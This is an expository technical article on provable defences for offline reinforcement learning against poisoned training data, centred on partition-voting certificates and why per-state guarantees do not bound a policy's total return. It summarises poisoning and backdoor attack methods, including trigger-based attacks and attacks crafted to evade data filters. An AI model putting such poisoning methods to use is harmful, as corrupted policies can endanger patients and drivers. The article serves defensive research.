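# Certifying the expected return of offline reinforcement learning policies against poisoned training data

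## Offline training, poisoned data and what a certificate promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. The program usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed log of past experience, such as hospital records or recordings of human drivers, and acts in the world only after training has ended. This suits settings where experiments would be dangerous or expensive, but anyone who can alter the log can alter the policy. Researchers call deliberate alteration of training data *poisoning*. A *certificate* against poisoning is a proven limit on the harm that a given amount of poisoning can do.

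Certificates for offline reinforcement learning come in two kinds. A per-state certificate proves that the policy's action in one state will stay the same. A return certificate proves that the policy's total reward will not fall below a stated number. Return certificates are harder to obtain, but they are closer to what a hospital or a carmaker would want to know.

### A hospital ward as a decision process

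Loop diuretics are drugs that drain excess fluid from the body, and doctors vary a good deal in when they start and stop them. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, learned a policy for that decision from the records of Michigan Medicine, a large academic hospital. They modelled the ward as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a chain of decisions under chance. It has these parts:

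- The state $s_t$ is the patient's condition on day $t$. The researchers compressed 243 features of the health record into 60 possible states.
- The action $a_t$ is the day's decision: give a loop diuretic or don't.
- The transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action.
- The reward $r_t$ is zero on every day but the last. It is then 100 if the patient left alive and −100 if the patient died.
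- The horizon $H$ is the number of time steps in an episode. Here an episode is one hospital stay, cut off after eight days.

A policy $\pi$ picks an action for each state. One logged step, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, is a *transition*, and the sequence of transitions in one stay is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and the quantity to maximise is its average, the expected return:

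$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for a little less; Lee's group set it at 0.99. Without discounting, $J$ is the percentage of stays that end in survival minus the percentage that end in death. In the training records, 5.2% of stays ended in death, so the expected return of the doctors' own practice was about 94.8 − 5.2 = 89.6. Proving that a policy's undiscounted expected return stays above 80 would also prove that mortality under it stays below 10%.

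$J$ averages over chance in the environment, since two patients in the same state can respond differently to the same drug. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise during training to obtain differential privacy, which limits how far a few data points can shift the outcome. Its $J$ averages over this training noise as well, so a policy from a single training run can still do worse than the certified lower bound. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the first framework to certify offline policies against poisoning, has many separately trained policies vote on each action, and its $J$ averages over the environment alone.

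### Why a log is a soft target

Many people handle medical logs. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned an hourly rule for starting vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They then tested the rule on three datasets from 227 other hospitals. Two of those datasets were public research databases. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the records, but the evidence that the rule works is also logged data, most of it recorded by people outside the team.

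Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume an even more open market, in which anybody can share experience data and developers train on it to save money. Their attacker looks for rare sequences of behaviour in the log, such as turns in driving data that mostly records driving straight ahead. The attacker then slightly alters the entries until the rare sequences look like common ones, which leaves the policy with little to learn from in those situations. Altering 1% of the data, with a perturbation magnitude of 5%, could cut performance by 90%. An attacker who could see only 1% of the data still achieved 86% of the effect.

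A developer who suspects a record has no good way to check it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a one-step decision problem that has two actions. Suppose the actions are two drugs and the log holds 10,000 treatments. Drug A appears in 500 of them and is recorded as working every time, while drug B appears in the other 9,500 and is recorded as working half the time. The developer knows that somebody may have altered up to 500 records. Drug A may always work, or it may never work and the attacker flipped all 500 outcomes. Both cases produce the same log, and choosing the wrong drug in either case lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points.

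Someone free to experiment could settle the question by trying drug A a few more times. An offline learner can't, and a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the log doesn't contain the information. Zhang's group formalize this in a theorem. When the log may contain few examples of some actions, any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy from clean data must fail badly on some poisoned data. A certificate must therefore start with an assumption about how much the attacker could have changed.

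### Two attackers and several ways of counting

Liu's group distinguish two kinds of poisoning by when the attacker acts. In *trajectory-level* poisoning, the attacker interferes while the data are being collected. If a monitor on the ward is tampered with, for example, a false reading on Monday changes what the doctor prescribes on Tuesday and how the patient is doing by Wednesday. Counting false readings would understate the damage, so they count whole trajectories. In *transition-level* poisoning, the attacker edits the database afterwards. A forged entry for Monday leaves Tuesday's entry unchanged, so they count single transitions.

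Each attacker can turn the clean data $D$ into any dataset in a particular set. For an attacker who changes trajectories, the set $\mathcal{B}_{trj}(D,r)$ contains every poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ that differs from $D$ by at most $r$ trajectory changes, where a change is an addition, a deletion or an alteration. The set $\mathcal{B}_{tra}(D,r)$ is defined the same way for transitions. Neither set limits how large a change may be, whereas Zhou's attacker keeps the perturbations small to avoid notice.

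A percentage of poisoned data can mislead unless it specifies whether it counts trajectories or transitions. The diuretic policy's training records held 29,765 stays (trajectories) and 226,178 daily windows (transitions), or about 7.6 windows per stay. An attacker with 1% of the stays controls 298 patients' records from beginning to end. An attacker with 1% of the windows could change a single day for each of some 2,260 patients, which is 7.6% of all stays. A trajectory-level certificate of size $r$ also covers edits to $r$ single transitions, because they touch at most $r$ trajectories. The reverse is not true, since a transition-level certificate of size $r$ does not cover an attacker who rewrites $r$ whole stays.

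Wu and colleagues consider only trajectories, and they count differently. Their poisoning size is the number of trajectories in the symmetric difference of the two datasets,

$$D\ominus\tilde D=(D\setminus\tilde D)\cup(\tilde D\setminus D),$$

that is, those in the clean data but not the poisoned data, plus those in the poisoned data but not the clean. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one. Replacing a trajectory counts as two, since the old version has gone and a new one has arrived. The convention fits their voting scheme, in which each policy trains on its own share of the data: a replacement can take a trajectory from one policy's share and put its substitute into another's, and so disturb two votes. For Liu and colleagues the same replacement is one alteration. With ward stays of average length, the counts come out as follows.

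| What the attacker does | Symmetric difference of trajectories | Changed trajectories | Changed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts 10 invented stays | 10 | 10 | about 76 |
| Deletes 10 stays | 10 | 10 | about 76 |
| Rewrites 10 stays completely | 20 | 10 | about 76 |
| Edits one day in each of 10 stays | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A certified size of 20 in *COPA* and one of 10 in Liu's trajectory count can therefore describe the same protection. Zhang's group instead measure the attack by the fraction $\epsilon$ of all transitions that the attacker replaces, as is common in robust statistics.

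### The two definitions

Let $\mathcal{M}$ stand for the entire training procedure, so that $\pi=\mathcal{M}(D)$ is the policy from clean data and $\tilde\pi=\mathcal{M}(\tilde D)$ the policy from poisoned data. Let $\mathcal{B}(D,r)$ be whichever set of poisoned datasets is in play. A per-state certificate of size $r$ at state $s$ is a proof that

$$\tilde\pi(s)=\pi(s)\quad\text{for every }\tilde D\in\mathcal{B}(D,r).$$

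A return certificate of size $r$ is a number $\underline{J}_r$ together with a proof that

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge\underline{J}_r\quad\text{for every }\tilde D\in\mathcal{B}(D,r).$$

A state's *tolerable poisoning threshold* is the largest $r$ for which the per-state statement holds at that state. Liu's group attach a probability of at least $1-\delta$ to both statements, with $\delta=0.001$ in their experiments. In their procedure, the uncertainty comes from estimating the clean policy's behaviour from a limited number of training runs and test episodes, not from the attacker. If the estimate is sound, the bound holds for all the poisoned datasets at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying many of them.

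The per-state definition doesn't depend on reward. If the clean policy withholds a diuretic from a patient who needs one, a per-state certificate guarantees that the poisoned policy will withhold it too. The return definition doesn't constrain individual actions, so a poisoned policy may act differently in every state as long as its expected return stays above the certified bound.

The order of the quantifiers matters in a return certificate. The number is fixed first, and the return must not fall below it for any poisoned dataset in the set. If the order were reversed, the statement would be only that for every poisoned dataset there is some number that the return does not fall below, which is true of any policy. The certificate must hold even if the attacker knows the number and the training method and picks the worst dataset in the set. There are far too many datasets to check one at a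 time, so the proof has to rest on some property of $\mathcal{M}$ that limits the effect of any small change in the data.

Both groups therefore alter the training itself, one by voting and the other by adding noise. Their certificates apply only to policies trained with these procedures, so they don't help a hospital that already has a policy trained in the ordinary way. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) similarly criticises earlier defences, including those that split the data among several models, for either failing against new attacks or not fitting general training settings. It proposes certifying standard, unmodified training instead.

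Both definitions start from clean data, but a hospital has only the data it received. This matters little for per-state certificates. If the received data are within $r$ changes of the clean data, the reverse is also true, so a certificate computed from the received data still shows that clean training would have led to the same action. A return certificate is harder to apply in reverse because its value depends on the return of the hospital's policy, which someone must first measure in an environment that has not been tampered with or estimate from records that may themselves be false.

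### Proof and track record

Most defences against poisoning come with no proof, and their designers test them against known attacks. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that a defence can pass such tests and still fail against an attack designed to evade it. They studied filters that discard anomalous training points before training begins. Many existing attacks, which were not designed with these filters in mind, were ineffective against them. The researchers then designed three attacks to get past the filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam detector from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

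Attacks on offline reinforcement learning are still improving. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces a "critical inefficiency" in earlier attacks to the rigid local limits they place on each change, which suggests that defences tested against those attacks were not tested very hard. A certificate covers every dataset in a given set, so it still holds against a better attack that chooses from that set.

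A certificate guarantees nothing outside that set. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on their certificates where an attacker could change many training records or modify the training algorithm. The certificates also assume that the policy runs in a clean environment, even if its training data was poisoned.

A return certificate covers only episodes in which nobody alters what the policy sees, which excludes much of what a backdoor attack is for. *CS-GBA* (2026) considers an attacker who may replace up to about 5% of transitions so that the trained policy takes a chosen harmful action whenever a trigger pattern appears in the state. Unaltered episodes need not contain the trigger, so the expected return over them can stay high. The certificate gives no lower bound on the return in episodes where the attacker shows the trigger. A per-state certificate computed at the triggered state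 would still guarantee that the poisoned policy acts there as the clean policy does, but the clean policy may also respond poorly to an altered state.

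## Voting among separately trained policies: a certificate for each state

One way to limit the effect of a small change in the log is to split the log into parts, train a separate policy on each part and have the policies vote on every action. A changed trajectory then affects only the policy trained on its part. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced this defence for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues adapted it to offline reinforcement learning, where the vote picks an action instead of a label. They compute per-state certificates directly from the vote counts, and their search for a bound on the return starts from the same counts.

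### Splitting the log

The split uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns data into a whole number. Wu and colleagues divide a trajectory's hash $h(\tau)$ by the number of partitions $u$, and the remainder is the number of the partition that trajectory $\tau$ goes into. For video games, their hash is the sum of all the pixel values in the trajectory's frames. An attacker could easily design a trajectory to land in a chosen partition, but this doesn't weaken the certificate, which already assumes that every changed trajectory lands where it does the most harm.

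The hash must depend only on the trajectory itself. Suppose a hospital sorted its patient stays by date and dealt them out in turn to 50 partitions. One invented stay near the start would push every later stay into the next partition, and all 50 policies would train on different data. With a hash, the same invented stay changes only one partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states the more general condition that items in a dataset may depend on one another, as long as no item affects which partition another item goes into. The certificate therefore still holds if two stays are statistically related, for example because the same doctor treated both patients.

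An ordinary offline learning algorithm then trains a separate *subpolicy* $\pi_i$ on each partition $D_i$. This training has to be deterministic, because otherwise a subpolicy could change its vote even if its data had not changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each partition before training and use the partition's number as the random seed.

At test time, each subpolicy votes for one action in the current state $s$. Action $a$ receives $n_a(s)$ votes, and the combined policy takes the action with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed ordering of the actions.

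### From vote margin to threshold

Adding or removing one trajectory can change at most one subpolicy. At worst, that subpolicy switches from the winning action to the runner-up, which takes one vote from the first and gives one to the second, so the margin shrinks by two. If $a$ is the winning action at the state $s_t$ reached at step $t$, the tolerable poisoning threshold is

$$\overline{K}_t=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a(s_t)-\max_{a'\neq a}\big(n_{a'}(s_t)+\mathbf{1}[a'<a]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

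The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The term $\mathbf{1}[a'<a]$ is 1 if the rival action $a'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 subpolicies vote 36 to 14 to give a patient a diuretic, a margin of 22. If ties go to giving the drug, the threshold is 22/2 = 11, because after 11 switches the vote is tied at 25 to 25 and the patient still gets the drug. If ties go to withholding it, the threshold is 21/2 rounded down, or 10. The poisoning size here is the symmetric difference, which counts a rewritten stay as one deletion and one insertion, so a threshold of 11 covers 11 inserted or deleted stays but only five rewritten ones.

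The threshold can't exceed half the number of subpolicies, even when the vote is unanimous. With 50 subpolicies, it is at most 25 trajectories, whether the log holds 30,000 stays or 3 million. Adding subpolicies raises this limit but leaves each one with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 50 partitions, the combined classifier got 70% of test images right, and at least half of all test images were both correctly classified and certified against nine insertions or deletions. With 250 partitions, accuracy fell to 56%, and the number of insertions or deletions certified for at least half the images fell to five. With 1,000, accuracy was below 50%, so fewer than half the images could meet both conditions at any attack size. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite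 Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each sample to train several voters.

Counting votes also requires a short list of possible actions, because two subpolicies that choose a steering angle will almost never choose exactly the same one. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, address this for the setting where many agents, some possibly malicious, train a shared policy without pooling their raw data. They assign agents to groups by hashing the agents' IDs, and each group trains a policy. For discrete actions, the policies vote, with a per-state guarantee like the one above. For continuous actions, they take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. They prove that an attack can move this point only a bounded distance if the number of malicious agents is less than half the number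 of groups.

### How tight the threshold is

Wu and colleagues prove that the threshold formula is tight. For any set of votes, there is some learning algorithm and some poisoned dataset, with one more changed trajectory than the threshold allows, for which the action changes. Their proof uses a learner that memorises its data and, in any state, repeats the action that earned the most in the nearest memorised state. The attacker picks $\overline{K}_t+1$ subpolicies that voted for the winning action and adds to each of their partitions one trajectory that contains the contested state, the action the attacker wants and an enormous reward.

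Most learners are less sensitive to poisoning than that. A neural network trained on thousands of trajectories might not change its vote because of a single new one. The proof shows that the vote counts alone cannot justify a larger threshold, but a real policy may withstand much more poisoning than its certificate guarantees.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, measured this gap for classifiers facing an attacker who can only flip labels. They computed how many labels the attacker would have to flip in each voter's partition to change its vote, then found the fewest flips that would change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, 10 partitions analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 partitions certified from vote counts alone. Their main results rely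 on a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks and cover only altered labels, so they don't transfer directly to a policy trained on rewritten trajectories, but they suggest that splitting a log very finely is an inefficient way to get a large certificate.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any defence could have. Other methods could then improve on it by at most that factor, which still leaves room for gains like those of Mohgaonkar and colleagues.

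### Pooling votes over time

Some votes in an episode are much closer than others. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters most when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Wu and colleagues call states like this, which are especially vulnerable to poisoning, *bottleneck states*. They say the subpolicies disagree in these states even though the best action is the same as it was a moment before. If so, the votes from the preceding steps can help. They propose two ways to use those votes, in addition to PARL, their name for simple voting on the current state.

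The first, TPARL, adds up the votes over a fixed window of the last $W$ states and takes the action with the highest total. A corrupted subpolicy can now do more damage, because it can change its vote at every step in the window. Suppose subpolicy $i$ voted $c_i(a)$ times for the winning action and $c_i(a')$ times for a rival. The most an attacker can do is turn all $W$ of its votes over to the rival, which shrinks the margin between the two actions by

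$$h_i=c_i(a)+W-c_i(a').$$

The attacker would corrupt the subpolicies with the largest $h_i$ first. The threshold is the number of subpolicies that can be corrupted in that order before the sum of their $h_i$ exceeds the margin, taking the rival for which this number is smallest. (Near the start of an episode, the window contains only the states reached so far.)

A cruder formula would divide the margin by $2W$, the most that any corrupted subpolicy can shrink it, and would sometimes certify less. For example, if three subpolicies each vote for action 1 four times and then for action 2 once in a window of five steps, the margin is 12 − 3 = 9. Because each subpolicy has already voted for action 2 once, corrupting it shrinks the margin by at most 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, so the policy can tolerate one corrupted subpolicy. The cruder formula divides 9 by 10 and certifies none.

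The second method, DPARL, chooses the window length at each step instead of fixing it in advance. It tries every length up to a maximum and keeps the one with the largest average vote margin per step. The attacker can therefore also try to change which length is chosen.

Wu and colleagues compare the three rules on an example with six subpolicies and two actions. The table gives the action each subpolicy votes for in states $s_0$ to $s_7$, where $s_7$ is the current state. Ties go to action 1.

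| Subpolicies | $s_0$–$s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$–$s_6$ | $s_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The last one | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All three rules choose action 1 at $s_7$, but with different thresholds:

- Simple voting sees a 3–3 tie. One corrupted subpolicy is enough to change the action, so the threshold is 0.
- TPARL with a window of seven counts 36 votes to 6, a margin of 30. Corrupting any of the three unanimous subpolicies costs 7 + 7 − 0 = 14. Two of them cost 28, which the margin can absorb, and three cost 42, which it can't. The threshold is 2.
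- DPARL with a maximum window of eight uses all eight states, where the margin is 42 − 6 = 36, or 4.5 per step. If an attacker turns one unanimous subpolicy entirely to action 2, the eight-step margin falls to 2.5 per step. That still beats the margin of 2 in favour of action 2 at $s_7$ alone, so the window and the action stay the same. With two such subpolicies, the eight-step margin drops to 0.5 while the margin at $s_7$ alone rises to 4. The rule switches to a one-step window and chooses action 2. The threshold is 1.

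The formula for TPARL is tight in the same sense as the one for simple voting, but the DPARL formula is not. Wu and colleagues leave a tighter one to future work.

### Results in two games and a driving simulator

Wu and colleagues tested the three rules in 2022 on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a driving simulator called Highway. They trained the subpolicies with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the average future reward of each action, and with QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of that reward. They split each log into 30 or 50 partitions, and also tried 100 in Highway.

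To summarise the thresholds over an episode, they introduced the *stability ratio*. They run the clean policy for $H$ steps, compute $\overline{K}_t$ at each step, and find the share of steps where it is at least some chosen size $\overline{K}$:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbf{1}\big[\overline{K}_t\ge\overline{K}\big].$$

If the thresholds in a five-step episode are 0, 2, 3, 3 and 7, the stability ratio at size 3 is 3/5. The ratio gives every step the same weight, regardless of how much depends on the action taken there. The researchers also report the average threshold, which is 3 here.

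The table below gives their results for DQN with 50 partitions, averaged over 20 runs of up to 1,000 steps in the Atari games and 30 steps in Highway. TPARL used a window of four steps, and DPARL a window of up to five.

| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward, standard training | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Clean reward, simple voting | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Clean reward, TPARL | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
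| Clean reward, DPARL | 11.9 | 45.0 | 22.5 |
| Average threshold, simple voting | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Average threshold, TPARL | 17.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Average threshold, DPARL | 16.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Freeway's average threshold of 16.8 out of a possible 25 means that the winning action typically led by about 34 votes out of 50, compared with only four or five in Breakout. The thresholds for simple voting grew roughly in proportion to the number of subpolicies. With 30 partitions, they averaged 9.9 in Freeway, 1.1 in Breakout and 4.4 in Highway. The choice of algorithm mattered less, though C51 did better than DQN in Highway, averaging 8.0 for simple voting with 50 partitions.

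Even the largest thresholds were only about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway log and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout log. Wu and colleagues point out that certificates for classifiers were not much larger on hard tasks. With a training set of 39,209 traffic sign images, Levine and Feizi certified about half the test images against 20 insertions or deletions, or 0.05% of the set.

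Simple voting reduced clean reward slightly in Freeway and not at all in Highway. In Breakout the average fell from 97.6 to 60.3, but the standard deviation under standard training was 117, so 20 runs are too few to measure the loss well. Liu and colleagues later reran simple voting with 50 partitions on their own, much smaller logs. With DQN, the clean reward was 325.7 in Breakout, against 385.4 without a defence, and 16.4 in Freeway, against 20.1. Both comparisons suggest that voting does reduce clean reward, by 15 to 20%. Voting also takes more computation, since 50 networks have to run at every step. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an episode with DPARL took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 in Breakout, compared with two or three seconds for a single policy.

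Pooling votes over time helped in Freeway because the player rarely needs to change action. The player crosses a road and moves forward most of the time, stopping only for traffic, so the action voted for two steps ago is usually still a good one. In Breakout, by contrast, the paddle has to keep changing direction to meet the ball, and in Highway the car has to react to the vehicles around it. In Wu and colleagues' Highway tests with DQN and 50 partitions, the policy changed its action at 56% of steps under simple voting, 40% under DPARL and 26% under TPARL, and the clean reward fell in the same order.

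Pooling can raise the thresholds, making actions harder for an attacker to change, but produce a much worse policy. In Breakout with C51 and 30 partitions, TPARL increased the average threshold from 1.1 to 1.4 and cut the clean reward from 51.8 to 13.6.

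## Why certified actions do not add up to a certified return

A per-state certificate covers one action in one state, but an episode consists of many actions. Even if most of them are safe, most of the return may not be, as a ten-step example shows.

A driverless car must drive ten steps along a mountain road. At each step it can follow the road or turn off, and it earns a reward of 1 for every step it survives. Turning off sends it over the edge, which ends the episode with no reward for that step. Fifty subpolicies vote on each action, and ties go to following the road. In nine of the ten states, the vote is 48 to 2 for following the road, so the tolerable poisoning threshold is 23, half the margin. In the fourth state, at a sharp bend, the vote is 27 to 23, so the threshold is 2.

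Suppose an attacker can insert three trajectories into the log. Nine of the ten states keep their certificates at that poisoning size, so the stability ratio is 90%, and the average threshold is 20.9. But the attacker only needs to change the action at the tenth state, the bend. If three subpolicies change their votes there, a 27–23 vote for the road becomes a 26–24 vote for the edge, and the car collects 3 instead of 10.

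### The weakest state on the path

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, the thresholds do guarantee the full clean return for poisoning sizes up to the smallest threshold on the clean path, $\min_t\overline{K}_t$. At poisoning size 2, for example, every state on the path has a certificate. The poisoned policy starts in the same state as the clean one and takes the same action, so it reaches the same second state, and so on to the end, for a return of 10.

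Above that size, the argument holds only up to the first state whose threshold is too small. If no reward is negative, the rewards collected before that state are a valid lower bound on the return. On the mountain road, this bound is 3 for any poisoning size from 3 to 23. It would be 0 if the bend came at the first step and 9 if the bend came at the last. The stability ratio would be 90% in all three cases, because it does not depend on the order of the states.

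Long episodes make the problem worse. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a Freeway episode lasts 2,000 steps by default. Suppose 99% of the states on the path have a large enough threshold and the other 1% are scattered at random. The agent then gets through 99 steps on average before it reaches a state whose threshold is too small, so the bound covers the rewards from about 5% of the episode.

### States the clean policy never visits

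Most wrong actions don't end an episode immediately. Suppose turning off at the bend leads to a side road that rejoins the main road a few steps later. Whether the car survives now depends on what the poisoned policy does on the side road. The states there have no thresholds, because Wu and colleagues compute them only for states along the clean policy's path.

The side road may well be more vulnerable. If the log contains few trips along it, the subpolicies have little data to learn from and may disagree, which would make the thresholds small. Even a large threshold would prove only that the poisoned policy acts there as the clean policy would. The clean policy never takes the side road, so its developers may not know that it would drive off the end.

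They could also put the car on the side road and count the votes there. But each action an attacker can change adds another branch, and two possible actions at each of ten steps make up to 1,024 sequences. Wu and colleagues compute their bound on the return by searching a tree of such branches.

### One budget, many changed actions

The poisoning size limits how much of the log changes, but it does not limit how many actions change as a result. A corrupted subpolicy votes in every state of every episode, so corrupting it once can benefit the attacker at every step.

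Suppose the eighth state also has a vote of 27 to 23. The same three insertions can always change both actions. Two groups of 27 subpolicies out of 50 must have at least 27 + 27 − 50 = 4 members in common, so at least four subpolicies vote for the road in both states, and the attacker can corrupt three of those. One inserted trajectory can change a subpolicy's vote in both states. Wu and colleagues' tightness proof for TPARL uses the same method, with each inserted trajectory covering every state in the window.

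With a third state like this, whether three corrupted subpolicies can change all three actions depends on which subpolicies voted for each action. They may be unable to, because three groups of 27 out of 50 need not have a member in common. The thresholds are 2 however the groups overlap, so they can't be used to decide this. Assuming that all the weak states flip together gives a valid bound, but sometimes a needlessly low one.

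### An environment with chance in it

So far every trip has followed the same road. Now suppose that after each step there is a 10% chance that roadworks divert the car onto a route where nobody has counted the votes. Even at poisoning size 2, where every state on the main road has a certificate, the guarantee shrinks. The first reward is certain, the second is certain only on the 90% of trips without an early diversion, and so on:

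$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^9=\frac{1-0.9^{10}}{0.1}\approx 6.5.$$

At poisoning size 3, only the first three terms remain, and the guaranteed expected return is 2.71. The clean policy may handle every diversion and earn 10 on every trip, but thresholds from the main road don't guarantee that the poisoned policy would do the same.

The calculation is a case of a general rule. Let $T_K$ be the first step at which a clean episode reaches a state without a certificate of size $K$. If no reward is negative, then for every poisoned dataset of that size

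$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t<T_K}r_t\right].$$

If both policies run on the same day, with the same traffic and roadworks, their actions cannot differ before step $T_K$. The poisoned policy therefore collects at least the rewards up to that point.

The average on the right is over clean episodes. A developer with a simulator can estimate it by running the clean policy many times and counting the votes at every state it visits, including those on diversions. If the thresholds on the diversions are large, the bound at size 2 rises back towards 10. This bound is a return certificate built from per-state ones, but it is loose because it gives no credit for reward earned after the first weak state.

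### Certificates that must all hold at once

The vote counts in the example are exact, but Liu and colleagues estimate their per-state certificates from 50 training runs, and each certificate holds with a probability of at least 99.9%. Protecting a whole episode requires all of them to hold together.

The usual way to handle this is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. If each certificate fails with probability at most 0.001, the chance that at least one fails over ten steps is at most 10 × 0.001 = 1%. The bound rises to 60% over the 600 steps of a default Breakout episode. Over the 2,000 steps of Freeway it is 200%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

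This obstacle is easier to remove than the others. To keep the total chance of failure over 2,000 steps at 0.1%, each certificate may fail with a probability of at most 0.0000005. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an estimated proportion, gives an error that grows with $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.0000005 raises $\ln(2/\delta)$ from 7.6 to 15.2, which training 100 policies instead of 50 would offset. Liu and colleagues don't need the extra policies, because they prove their bound on the return directly instead of combining per-state certificates.

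### What a changed action costs

A wrong turn at the bend lowers the return more than a wrong turn at the last step. An identity called the performance difference lemma quantifies this exactly. Kakade and Langford gave one of the first versions in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), for discounted rewards, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) gives one for episodes with a fixed number of steps.

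The lemma needs three quantities:

- The value $V_t^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from step $t$ onwards for a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$.
- The action value $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the same, except that the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards.
- The advantage $A_t^\pi(s,a)=Q_t^\pi(s,a)-V_t^\pi(s)$ is what a single departure from $\pi$ gains or loses.

For a clean policy $\pi$ and a poisoned policy $\tilde\pi$, without discounting,

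$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}A_t^{\pi}\big(s_t,\tilde\pi(s_t)\big)\right].$$

The proof adds up the advantages along an episode of the poisoned policy. On average, the advantage at step $t$ equals $r_t+V_{t+1}^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_t^\pi(s_t)$, so every value except the starting state's cancels in the sum. This leaves the poisoned policy's total reward minus the value of the starting state, whose averages are $J(\tilde\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the same cancellation to prove the discounted version.

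On the original mountain road, the poisoned policy takes the same actions as the clean one in the first three states, so the advantages there are zero. At the bend, following the road earns the seven remaining rewards and turning off earns nothing, so the advantage is −7. The lemma therefore gives −7, which matches the difference in returns, 3 − 10.

A per-state certificate proves that one advantage in the sum is zero whenever the poisoned policy reaches that state. It does not show how often the poisoned policy reaches the other states or how much a wrong action there reduces the return. The average in the lemma is over states that the *poisoned* policy visits, and each possible attack may produce a different poisoned policy.

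*Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) also gives a second form of the lemma, which averages over the other policy's states. This form lets a developer use the clean path, where the thresholds are known. But it requires the poisoned policy's action values, which are just as hard to determine as the states that policy visits.

### How small error rates grow

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's decisions, ran into the same problem. A trained learner may rarely err in the states the expert visits, but one mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it may keep making mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound in this way and derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020)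 attributes the problem to a shift between the expert's states, on which the learner trains, and the states the learner itself visits, on which its performance depends.

Here the clean policy is the expert and the poisoned policy is the learner. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the expert's states, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The expected number of errors along the expert's path is at most $\varepsilon H$. Leaving the path can reduce the total reward by up to $H$, so the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon H^2$.

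The table shows how much this matters when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The middle column is for a mountain road on which the car has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step.

| Steps | Loss if each error costs one reward ($\varepsilon H$) | Loss if the first error ends the episode | Worst-case bound ($\varepsilon H^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

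Over 1,000 steps, a car that gets 99% of its decisions right loses 90% of its return. The worst-case bound on this loss is useless over that many steps because it is ten times the largest possible return.

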